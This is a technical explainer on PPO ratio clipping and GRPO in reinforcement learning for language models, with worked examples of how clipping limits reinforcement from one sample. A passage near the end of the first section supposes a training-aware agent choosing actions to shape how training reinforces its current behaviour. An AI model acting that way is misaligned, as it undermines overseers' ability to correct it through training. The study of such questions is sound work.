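# PPO ratio clipping and the limit it sets on reinforcement from one sample

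## How PPO turns a reward into a change in behaviour

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives scores for the results and changes so as to score better. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it at OpenAI and, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It has since become a common tool for the last stages of training large language models. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ChatGPT was largely known to use a variant of PPO and that many early efforts elsewhere built on it.

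PPO's best-known feature is clipping, a rule that stops a sample from pushing the model further once the model has moved a set distance in the direction of the score. Clipping affects only one of the steps by which a score changes the model, so this section describes those steps first.

### From a reward to a weight change

The model being trained is a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. An action is a set of joint torques for a simulated robot, and the next token (a word or part of one) for a language model. The probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ.

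The policy first samples an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The training code then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets in that situation. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. A reward of 1 gives an advantage of +0.8 where the policy usually gets 0.2, but only +0.1 where it usually gets 0.9.

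The advantage then enters the policy gradient, the formula that says which way to move the weights:

$$\hat{g} = \text{average over samples of } \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \times \hat{A} \right]$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Â is the estimated advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. Likely actions are sampled more often, so they would otherwise have more influence on the weights. Using the gradient of the logarithm cancels this effect by dividing each update by the action's probability.

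Subtracting a baseline does not bias this average. Probabilities over all actions sum to one, so the pushes from a constant added to every reward cancel out in expectation. The baseline reduces the noise, which Lambert describes as worst where rewards are sparse and most samples score 0 or 1. An answer that scores 0 produces no push without a baseline, but with a baseline of 0.5 its probability is pushed down.

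Suppose a policy has only two actions and samples one that had probability 0.2. The network computes the probabilities by applying a softmax to one raw score per action, and training adjusts those two scores directly with a learning rate of 0.1. After one training step, an advantage of +1 raises the probability of the sampled action from 0.200 to 0.227, an advantage of +2 raises it to 0.256, and an advantage of −1 lowers it to 0.176. A sample's reinforcement is the change that training on it causes in the probability of the sampled action. In a real network, different situations share weights, so a step on one sample also shifts the probabilities of actions in other situations.

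### Why training reuses samples, and what goes wrong

PPO works in iterations. In each iteration, a fixed policy generates a batch of samples, and training then updates the weights on that batch. The next iteration starts with fresh samples from the updated policy. An update step is one change of the weights, and a pass, which most papers call an epoch, uses every sample in the batch once. Training code usually splits the batch into minibatches and takes a step on each, so one pass can contain many steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a large run in which each iteration produced 8,192 responses, which the code split at random into 16 minibatches of 512 for a single pass. That makes 16 update steps per iteration, so the 10,400 steps of the R1-Zero run amount to 650 iterations.

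PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch because samples can be slow to produce. Ordinary policy-gradient methods use each sample for one update and then discard it, which is wasteful when producing it means running a simulator or having a model write a long answer. Lambert calls sampling by far the stronger bottleneck for reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens. He says one to four gradient steps per batch is common.

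Reusing a sample breaks an assumption of the policy gradient, which averages over actions sampled from the *current* policy. After the first update step, the current policy is no longer the one that produced the data. In the earlier two-action example, applying the same sample, with its advantage of +1, four times in a row raises the action's probability from 0.200 to 0.227, 0.255, 0.284 and 0.314. One draw has then raised the probability by more than half, without any check on whether the action is still better than average or the draw was lucky.

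Schulman and colleagues write that repeated steps on the plain log-probability objective often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their evidence is a test on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, scored so that the initial random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A version that weighted each sample by the probability ratio (explained below), with nothing to limit the change in the policy, averaged −0.39, because on one task, a running half-cheetah, it ended up far worse than the random policy. They report similar or worse results for the log-probability objective but don't print them.

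### The TRPO constraint and the probability ratio

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) had already identified the source of the problem. Training on old samples maximises a surrogate for the policy's true performance, which weights situations by how often the old policy met them. The surrogate therefore ignores changes in which situations the policy meets, such as the new body positions a robot falls into when its gait changes. It agrees with true performance for a small enough change in the policy, but it doesn't indicate how small that change must be.

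Their answer was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which puts an explicit limit on the change. It measures the change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are the same:

$$\text{maximise the average of } \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \hat{A} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}) \le \delta$$

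The theory behind TRPO supports a penalty on KL divergence rather than a hard limit. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" proves that true performance is at least the surrogate minus C times the largest KL divergence in any situation. Here C = 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the size of the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. An update that maximises this lower bound never makes the policy worse. But for γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps. A smaller coefficient is hard to choose well, so TRPO uses the hard limit δ instead. The limit applies to the average KL divergence over situations, because a separate constraint for each situation would be impractical to enforce. All the paper's robot experiments used δ = 0.01. In the two-action example, the KL divergence after each of the four repeated steps is about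 0.002, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.033, so a limit of 0.01 would allow two steps but not three.

TRPO's limit worked better than a fixed penalty. With a penalty, the simulated hopper and walker never learned to move forward, even with a tuned step size, while TRPO solved all the locomotion tasks. However, TRPO needs a more elaborate optimiser, which solves the constrained problem approximately and then searches along the resulting direction for an acceptable step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* adds that TRPO does not fit networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units) or that share weights between the policy and the baseline estimate.

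PPO keeps the probability ratio from TRPO's objective and drops the constraint. The ratio is the action's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It corrects for the mismatch between the old data and the new policy, so an action that the new policy would choose 1.5 times as often counts 1.5 times as much. At the first step of an iteration, the two policies are the same and every ratio is 1. Over the four steps of the example, the ratio rises to 1.13, 1.28, 1.42 and 1.57.

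Clipping sets a range around 1 for each sampled action's probability ratio, often 0.8 to 1.2. Once a well-rewarded action's ratio rises above the range, its sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens when a poorly rewarded action's ratio falls below it. In the example, the sample would stop contributing after the second step, with the ratio already somewhat past 1.2. The aim is to make reusing samples safe without TRPO's more complex optimization. As a by-product, clipping also limits the effect of a large reward.

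### Language models and the group-relative advantage

When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The reward usually comes once, for the whole response. It may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. The ratio depends on whether it is computed per token or per response, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the response becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Lambert notes that, in practice, language-model training computes the objective token by token.

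A single reward for a long response leaves PPO with the problem of finding a baseline for each token in it. PPO's solution is a value network, which predicts the final reward from each point in the response and is typically about as large as the policy itself. Shao and colleagues removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and gives every token in a response the same advantage:

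$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The ratio and the clipping stay as they are in PPO. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, treats the advantage estimate and the clipped objective as separable choices. The distinction is useful because each can weaken the effect of a reward in a different way.

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and gets it right twice. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is 0.5. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of responses, which also gives 0.5. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones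 get −1. The other common convention divides by one less than the number of responses, which gives advantages of ±0.87. *OR Else* lists this choice and group size among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

Changing the rewards in this example shows how loosely reward and advantage hang together:

| Rewards of the four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
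| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 100, 1, 0, 0 | 25.25 | 43.16 | +1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59 |

Multiplying the reward for a right answer by ten doesn't change its advantage. If all four answers are right, each earns the full reward but has an advantage of zero, because none is better than the others (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). In the last row, one response earns 100 and has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone right answer with a reward of 1. A second right answer, which had an advantage of +1 in the first row, now has a negative one. No response in a group of four can have an advantage above √3, or about 1.73, whatever its reward. With the 16 responses per question that DeepSeek used for R1, the limit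 is √15, or about 3.87. Extra reward can therefore stop increasing the advantage before clipping has any effect. This limit comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division, so a tenfold reward gives a tenfold advantage.

Tokens with the same advantage can also be reinforced by different amounts. In the original example, every token of the two right answers has an advantage of +1. In the two-action calculation, one step would raise a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.227, but from 0.95 to only 0.9505, because 0.95 is already close to 1. GRPO also averages over the length of each response, so a token in a 100-token answer carries ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* uses the term "gradient coefficient" for what the algorithm computes from the reward at this stage,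 which sets the size of the penalty or reinforcement for each piece of data.

Clipping acts at the last step, where the advantage determines how strongly a sample is reinforced. It leaves the reward and the advantage unchanged, but removes a sample's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. In DeepSeekMath's reinforcement-learning run, the policy received a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was exactly 1 when the code computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect. With many updates per batch, clipping can remove much of the gradient, and two samples with very different advantages may both end with ratios near the same limit.

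For most purposes, the limit that clipping sets on reinforcement from one sample is a detail of optimisation, but it matters more for an agent that knows how its training works and chooses its actions with the training in mind. Such an agent might want a high reward, or it might want training to make its present way of acting more likely. As long as more reward brings more reinforcement, the two aims lead to much the same actions. If more reward stops producing more reinforcement past some point, do they lead to different actions?

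## What clipping does to the gradient of one sample

Whether a larger reward keeps bringing more reinforcement depends on how a sample's gradient changes as its action's probability ratio moves away from 1. A short formula gives this change, but popular descriptions of it are often slightly wrong.

### The clipped objective and its gradient

For one sample, Schulman and colleagues maximise

$$L = \min\left( r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A} \right)$$

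where r is the probability ratio and Â the advantage. The clip function leaves r alone if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the value that did best in their robot tests, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual values. The training objective is the average of L over the samples.

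The first term inside the minimum is the unclipped objective, which PPO took from TRPO. The second is the same product with the ratio clipped to the range. Suppose the advantage is +1. At a ratio of 1.5, the terms are 1.5 and 1.2, so L is 1.2 and stays there if the ratio rises further. At a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8, so L is 0.5 and increases as the ratio rises. If the advantage is −1, L is flat at low ratios instead. At 0.5, the terms are −0.5 and −0.8, so L is −0.8 and stays there if the ratio falls further. At 1.5, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, so L is −1.5 and increases as the ratio falls.

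Liu (2026) proves in *The Clipping Function in PPO* that the whole formula equals min(rÂ, Â + ε|Â|). Each sample's contribution to the objective therefore has a single ceiling. With ε = 0.2, the ceiling is 1.2 for an advantage of +1 and −0.8 for an advantage of −1. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, OpenAI's documentation for its teaching code, uses an equivalent simplification.

A sample moves the weights only where L changes with r. There the gradient of L is Â times the gradient of r, and the gradient of r is r times the gradient of the log-probability. This gives the form that Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, work with:

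$$\nabla_\theta L = \begin{cases} r\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } |r-1| < \epsilon, \text{ or if } r-1 \text{ and } \hat{A} \text{ have opposite signs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Compared with the plain policy gradient, the formula adds an on/off condition and a weight r. The condition has six cases, written here for a range of 0.8 to 1.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | L | Multiplier on the log-probability gradient | Effect on the action |
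|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | rÂ | rÂ, less than 0.8Â | Weak push up |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | rÂ | rÂ | Push up |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2Â | 0 | None |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8Â | 0 | None |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | rÂ | rÂ | Push down |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | rÂ | rÂ, more than 1.2 times Â in size | Strong push down |

The gradient is zero in only two of the four cases where the ratio is outside the range, and summaries tend to omit this. Hugging Face's *Visualize the Clipped Surrogate Objective Function*, a page of its reinforcement-learning course, explains all six cases correctly but ends by saying that the gradient is zero whenever the ratio is outside the range. Oakland University's *PPO Clipped Surrogate Objective*, an interactive lecture demonstration, marks the gradient as "full" in the other two cases, the corrective ones. This is correct for the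 gradient with respect to the ratio, since that gradient is Â. The gradient with respect to the weights has an additional factor of r, which can be very small or very large outside the range.

Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction. With only the clipped term, a rewarded action whose probability had fallen below 0.8 of its old value would have no gradient to raise it again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested this version and reported that it performed extremely badly.

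### The first step ignores the clip range

Every ratio r is 1 at the start of an iteration, so no sample is clipped. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped objective. Since the weight r is 1, the step is also identical to an ordinary policy-gradient step, and doubling a sample's advantage doubles its contribution.

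Clipping does not limit the first step, because it compares the policy before a step with the policy that produced the data and does not depend on where the step will land. Two recent descriptions suggest otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that the update "caps how far it will move in a single step". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that clipping prevents extreme updates by "limiting how strongly any single sample can influence learning".

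Other parts of the training code do limit the first step. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents that OpenAI's reference code normalises advantages within each minibatch, as GRPO does within a group of responses. A normalised advantage depends on how far the original stands out from the others in its minibatch, and in a minibatch of 64 it can't exceed about 7.9. Engstrom and colleagues list further measures in the same code, including clipping rewards to a preset range such as −10 to 10 and scaling down the whole gradient when its length exceeds 0.5. Adam, the optimiser in most PPO code, divides each weight's step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so making all the gradients ten times larger doesn't make the steps ten times larger. These measures would limit the effect of a huge reward even without ratio clipping.

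### A worked example

In this example of later steps, the policy again has two actions and samples one that had probability 0.2. This time training adjusts only the raw score of the sampled action, so each step is about half as large as in the earlier calculation. The learning rate is 0.1 and the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2.

With an advantage of +1, the gradient on the score is r × (1 − p) × Â, where p is the current probability. At the start this is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the score rises by 0.08 and the probability goes from 0.200 to 0.213. The ratio is now 1.066. A second step on the same sample takes it to 1.138 and a third to 1.217. Because the ratio is then above 1.2, the gradient is zero and further steps on this sample do not change the policy.

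The table repeats the calculation for other advantages, always using the sample until its gradient vanishes.

| Advantage | Ratio after one step | After two steps | Steps until the gradient vanishes | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.032 | 1.066 | 6 | 1.220 |
| 1 | 1.066 | 1.138 | 3 | 1.217 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 1.295 | 2 | 1.295 |
| 2.9 | 1.199 | 1.456 | 2 | 1.456 |
| 3 | 1.206 | 1.206 | 1 | 1.206 |
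| 10 | 1.787 | 1.787 | 1 | 1.787 |

Samples with advantages of 0.5, 1 and 3 all end with ratios within 0.02 of the upper bound. Increasing the advantage sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, adds almost no reinforcement and only gets the action to the bound sooner. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model training, where larger advantages move the ratio away from 1 faster and clipping starts earlier.

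The other rows don't follow the pattern. An advantage of 10 ends at 1.787 because its only step starts from a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect. An advantage of 2.9 ends at 1.456, much further than an advantage of 3. Its first step stops at 1.199, just inside the range, so it gets a second full step, while the advantage of 3 crosses the bound on its first step and gets no second one. An advantage would have to exceed 6.2 to move the ratio as far in a single step. So with steps this coarse, more reward can mean less reinforcement. The effect shrinks with the step size, since the ratio can pass the bound by at most the length of the last step before the gradient vanishes.

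### Why overshoot stays

Clipping stops a sample from pushing its ratio further past the clip range, but it does not bring back a ratio that has overshot, because the objective is flat past the bound. Liu points out that for a sample with a fixed positive advantage, every ratio from 1.2 to infinity gives the same, maximal value of L. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, only a region where the gradient is not zero, and that a step can move the policy arbitrarily far outside that region.

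Hsu and colleagues show how a single reward can do damage this way. In their toy task, an action is a number on a line. Reward forms a narrow peak around −0.9, and outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8 there is only noise. The policy is a bell curve whose centre and width PPO adjusts. It moves to the peak within a few iterations and narrows around it, but at about the tenth iteration it starts to drift into the noise, and the reward collapses. As the curve narrows, the log-probability of an action in its tail becomes more sensitive to the centre and width, so one such sample can produce a very large step. The next batch then comes from a region with no signal to lead the policy back. The example is artificial. According to the paper, the problem does not show up in the usual robot benchmarks because they bound the range of actions and their rewards mostly change smoothly.

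Other samples can also cause overshoot. A sample past its bound contributes no gradient, but the rest of the batch keeps changing the weights they share. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that increases a clipped ratio, a small enough step along it pushes that ratio further past its bound. The two likely causes they name are samples with similar gradients and optimisers with momentum, which keep applying part of earlier gradients. An action with a tiny advantage can end at a ratio of 1.5 because similar actions earned large rewards. Such overshoot is not rare. With a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) found ratios as high as 4.48.

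Liu lists several reasons why ratios still tend to stay moderate. Training starts from a ratio of 1, samples with positive and negative advantages pull the shared weights in different directions, and many runs add a penalty on the KL divergence. The same action can also receive a positive advantage in one sample and a negative one in another. The negative samples pull the ratio back when it is above 1.2, and Liu proves that when both kinds are present, the objective's optimum lies inside the clipping range. OpenAI's teaching code instead stops early if the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. By default, it allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch.

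### When a sample's own reward can trigger its clipping

In the example, the sample reached its bound because the code used it repeatedly. A sample's reward affects its ratio only after a step on that sample, and clipping can only remove the gradient of a later step. The reward can therefore cause the sample's own clipping only if training uses the sample at least twice. More uses lower the advantage needed. With two uses, the advantage in the example must be just over 2.9 for the first step to cross the bound and the second to have zero gradient. With three uses about 1.4 is enough, and with four about 0.93. Below the threshold for a given number of uses, a larger reward always brings more reinforcement.

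Many language-model runs use each sample once, as the R1-Zero run did with its 16 minibatches per iteration. Clipping could not affect the first minibatch, because the policy had not yet changed. By the sixteenth, 15 updates on other responses had changed the policy. Those updates determined whether the ratio of a token in that minibatch had passed its bound, and the token's own reward had no effect on this.

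Suppose a token in that last minibatch has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.25. Its gradient is zero, and would be zero even with an advantage of +100. If its ratio is 1.19 instead, it gets the full gradient, weighted by 1.19, and there are no later steps on that token for clipping to block. With an advantage of +100, that gradient would be a hundred times as large. In a single pass, therefore, updates on other samples determine whether a sample is clipped, and clipping does not limit the effect of an unclipped sample's reward. Which samples are clipped depends partly on the order of the minibatches, which the code shuffles.

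Momentum carries a sample's gradient into later steps, so its reward keeps affecting the model for a while after the sample's only use. Several samples can also share a ratio. If four correct answers to a question begin with the same word, that word has the same old and new probabilities in all four, so they reach the bound together there. The reward for one sample can therefore help to clip another, though mostly near the beginning of the responses, because the texts soon diverge and later tokens have different contexts.

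In asynchronous training, a sample's ratio can lie outside the clipping range before its first use, because these systems save time by generating samples with an older copy of the policy while training continues. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that clipping is inactive as long as the policy being trained is close enough to the one that generated the sample. When the two are further apart, clipping removes updates that would push the policy in a direction it has already moved. A rewarded action that has become much more likely since it was sampled may therefore get no reinforcement, however large its reward.

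### Raises and cuts get different treatment

Even with the same ε on both sides, decreasing an action's probability to its clipping bound can take more steps than increasing it. In the example, an advantage of −1 gives ratios of 0.938, 0.881, 0.829 and 0.783, so the decrease takes four steps to cross its bound, while the increase took three. One reason is that the factor r in the gradient grows as the probability increases and shrinks as it decreases. The other is that 0.8 is proportionally further from 1 than 1.2 is, since the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25. If an action's ratio ends one iteration at 1.2 and the next at 0.8, its probability is 0.96 times what it was before the two iterations.

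Clipping never applies when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction, up for a penalised action or down for a rewarded one, so the factor r can greatly change the size of the gradient. If a penalised action had probability 0.01 when the policy sampled it, and updates on other samples have since raised it to 0.5, its ratio is 50 and the gradient on its logit is about 25 times its initial size. If a rewarded action has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, its ratio is 0.1 and the gradient that should raise it again is about an eighth of its initial size.

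This weighting is the ratio's normal correction for old data, and it gives more weight to an action the policy now takes half the time than to one it has nearly abandoned. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that the weighting becomes harmful when the advantage itself is unreliable. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a sound step in a wrong answer gets a negative one. In their example, two responses differ only in the last token, yet the first eight tokens get a positive advantage in one and a negative advantage in the other. If a token with a negative advantage has also become more likely, the formula doesn't limit how hard it is pushed down, and they blame these pushes for policies that settle on fewer and fewer ways of solving a problem. Standard PPO also lacks this limit, but they think its token-by-token advantages make large errors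 on useful tokens rarer. Dual-clip PPO, an older variant, does limit the push on penalised actions. For a rewarded action that has become less likely, the push is already limited because r is below 1.

No probability can exceed 1, so an action that starts at probability p can reach a ratio of at most 1/p. When p is above 0.833, that maximum is below the upper clipping bound of 1.2, so clipping never stops increases in the action's probability. For example, an action that starts at 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1.11. Clipping can still stop decreases, since the same action reaches the lower bound of 0.8 when its probability falls to 0.72. *BandPO* (2026), a paper on bounds that depend on the probability, describes the upper bound as vacuous at these high starting probabilities.

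An unlikely action reaches the upper bound after a very small gain in probability. The bound allows a gain of at most 0.2 times the old probability, so an action that starts at 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before its gradient vanishes, although it has room to gain 0.92. *BandPO* treats this as premature clipping, which stops a policy from learning good but unusual actions. Rare actions also reach the bound after a smaller increase in score. If a step raises an action's score by 0.2, the ratio becomes 1.219 for an action that had probability 0.01, 1.100 for one at 0.5 and 1.018 for one at 0.9. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives the same tendency for language-model tokens, whose ratios spread more widely when their probabilities are low. A single clip range therefore clips rare tokens more often than common ones, which the paper shows biases the expected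 gradient and can change which tokens dominate an update. Clipping thus mainly limits the reinforcement of unlikely actions, and a policy can become more certain of the actions it already favors without reaching the bound.

### A limit on speed, not on the total

Every ratio resets to 1 at the start of the next iteration, so an action that ended at 1.2 times its old probability can rise by another factor of 1.2.

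Suppose an action starts at 1% probability, gets a positive advantage in every iteration and ends each one exactly at the upper bound. With a bound of 1.2, it reaches 50% in 22 iterations, because 1.2^22 is the first power of 1.2 above 50. Once it passes 83.3%, the bound no longer affects it, because a 1.2-fold increase would take its probability above 100%. With a bound of 1.28, which some language-model runs use, it reaches 50% in 16 iterations. An action that ends each iteration at the lower bound of 0.8 falls from 50% to below 1% in 18. The R1-Zero run had about 650 iterations.

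For a language model, the limit is looser than it appears from these figures because PPO clips the ratio of each token separately. If 20 tokens in a response each end at a ratio of 1.2 and the others don't change, the response becomes about 38 times as likely in one iteration.

Experiments support the distinction between the speed of reinforcement and its total. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) compares clipped updates that take several steps per batch with a plain update. This comparison computes the expected update exactly, so it has no sampling noise. Clipping was active on 54% to 100% of the samples early in training, yet every run converged to the same policy as the plain update. This matches the formula, because a policy that a plain update would leave unchanged also gives a zero gradient at a ratio of 1. The comparison doesn't show what happens with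 a finite batch, where later passes increasingly fit the noise in that batch.

Clipping limits the size of each raise in an action's probability, but small raises can also compound in a bad direction. Hsu and colleagues set up a task with 100 actions. Half earn nothing, one earns 1 on average, and the rest earn about 0.5. A batch often contains no sample of the best action. PPO then raises the probabilities of the mediocre actions by up to a factor of 1.2, the best action becomes less likely to appear in the next batch, and the cycle repeats. In about half the runs, the policy got stuck on mediocre actions. Reducing the learning rate a hundredfold still left 15% of the runs stuck, while a version that penalised KL divergence instead of clipping succeeded in all 20 runs.

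The count of 22 iterations also assumes that the rare action appears in every batch. If a model answers a question 16 times per iteration, an answer with probability 1% appears in only about 15% of iterations, and in the others there is no reward to reinforce it. It can take longer to sample a rare action for the first time than to raise its probability afterwards, even though clipping slows that increase.

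## What theory says the finished update looks like

The worked examples covered a few steps on one sample. If training instead kept optimising the clipped objective on one batch until nothing more could be gained, which ratios would it reach, and how much would they depend on the size of the advantage?

### Clipping as a classification problem

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) treats each sample as an example in a classification problem. The classifier outputs a number for each example, whose sign should match the example's label, +1 or −1. A standard training loss is the hinge loss, max(0, margin − label × number), which is positive until the number is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin, and zero from there on.

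In PPO, the label is the sign of the advantage, the number is r − 1 and the margin is ε. The size of the advantage is a weight on the loss. The clipped objective then equals the ceiling that Liu derived minus the weighted loss:

$$L = \hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}| \;-\; |\hat{A}| \times \max\left(0,\ \epsilon - \text{sign}(\hat{A})(r-1)\right)$$

With ε = 0.2, a sample with an advantage of +5 starts the iteration with a weighted loss of 1, and one with an advantage of +0.1 starts with 0.02. The first sample's gradient is fifty times as large as the second's, but both losses reach zero at the same ratio, 1.2.

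Huang and colleagues use this reading to explain why PPO tolerates poor advantage estimates. An estimate does the most harm when it has the wrong sign, because the sample then pushes the action's probability in the wrong direction. If the value network is accurate, wrong signs occur mainly when the true advantage is close to zero, where the weight is small. The argument fits GRPO less well, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

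Under this reading, the ratio is only one possible classifier. Another is the difference between the new and old probabilities. With that classifier, a margin of 0.1 lets an action's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.11, an elevenfold increase, whereas the same margin on the ratio would stop it at 0.011.

### Noisy advantages and the sign of their mean

The objective for one positive sample is flat from a ratio of 1.2 upwards, so no single ratio is best. There is a best ratio when samples of the same action have advantages of opposite signs. Suppose an action gets an advantage of +4 half the time and −2 the other half, for a mean of +1. On average, the good outcomes add 2 × min(r, 1.2) to the objective, where r is the ratio, and the bad ones subtract max(r, 0.8). The total rises from 0.8 at a ratio of 0.8 to 1.0 at a ratio of 1, and reaches a peak of 1.2 at a ratio of 1.2. Above that, only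 the bad outcomes still change it, so it falls to 0.9 at a ratio of 1.5.

If the two outcomes are +2 and −4 instead, the mean is −1 and the best ratio is 0.8. Liu proves more generally that when an action's advantage can take either sign, the best ratio is 1 + ε if the mean is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative. A mean of +0.01 therefore gives the same ratio as a mean of +100. If the mean is zero, every ratio from 1 − ε to 1 + ε is equally good.

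In language-model training, the rule applies mostly to the opening tokens that several responses share. A later token usually has only one sample, so the sign of that sample's advantage estimate determines the direction of the update, even if the sign is due to chance.

### A KL penalty makes the size matter again

Many runs add a KL penalty with a coefficient β that sets its strength. For one action considered alone, Liu finds that the best ratio then becomes exp(mean advantage / β), clipped to the range. With β = 1, a mean advantage of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.105, and a mean of 0.15 gives 1.162. Any mean above about 0.182 gives the upper limit, 1.2, and any mean below about −0.223 gives the lower limit, 0.8.

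The size of the advantage therefore matters only when the advantage is between about −0.2β and 0.2β. With a GRPO advantage of +1, the ratio would end at the upper bound unless β were larger than about 5.5.

### Why the bounds leak

So far each action's ratio could take any value, but the probabilities of all the actions in a situation must sum to one. Liu's main theorem adds this requirement. The best ratio is then

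$$r^* = \text{clip}\left(e^{(\bar{A}-\lambda)/\beta},\ \min\left(1-\epsilon,\ e^{(A^+-\lambda)/\beta}\right),\ \max\left(1+\epsilon,\ e^{(A^--\lambda)/\beta}\right)\right)$$

where Ā is the action's mean advantage, A⁺ the average of its positive parts (2 in the example of +4 and −2) and A⁻ the average of its negative parts (−1 in that example). The constant λ is the same for all actions in a situation and takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. The second and third terms are the lower and upper bounds. They are usually 0.8 and 1.2, but the lower one can fall and the upper one can rise, which Liu calls "leaky" clipping.

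For example, suppose the first of two actions has probability 0.2 and an advantage of +4, the second has probability 0.8 and an advantage of −1, and β is 1. Once the first action's ratio passes 1.2, raising it further doesn't directly increase the objective. But lowering the second action's probability still increases the objective until that action's ratio reaches 0.8, and the first action gains the probability the second loses. The second action ends at 0.64 and the first at 0.36, which makes the first action's ratio 1.8. Multiplying both advantages by ten doesn't change these probabilities. Without the KL penalty, the objective has the same value for every first-action probability from 0.36 to 1.

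If the baseline is too low by 1, both advantages rise by 1, to +5 and 0. Samples of the second action then no longer push its probability down. The first action stops at a ratio of 1.2, so its probability rises by 0.04 instead of 0.16. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the ordinary policy gradient, but it can change the clipped update. With clipping, an error in the value network can therefore change how much an action's probability rises, even if the ranking of the actions stays the same. In Liu's illustration, with noisy advantages and β = 0.1, shifting all advantages by 0.2 in either direction is enough to make the bounds leak.

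### Three ways reinforcement can depend on the advantage

Huang and colleagues write that policy updates "scale with advantage magnitudes", with the sign giving the direction. In Liu's result, the update at the optimum depends only on the advantage's sign. Both are correct, because Liu's result applies when optimisation is complete and Huang and colleagues describe updates before that point.

Huang and colleagues analyse entropic mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Before the rescaling, each step with a non-zero gradient adds η × Â to the action's log probability, where η is the step size.

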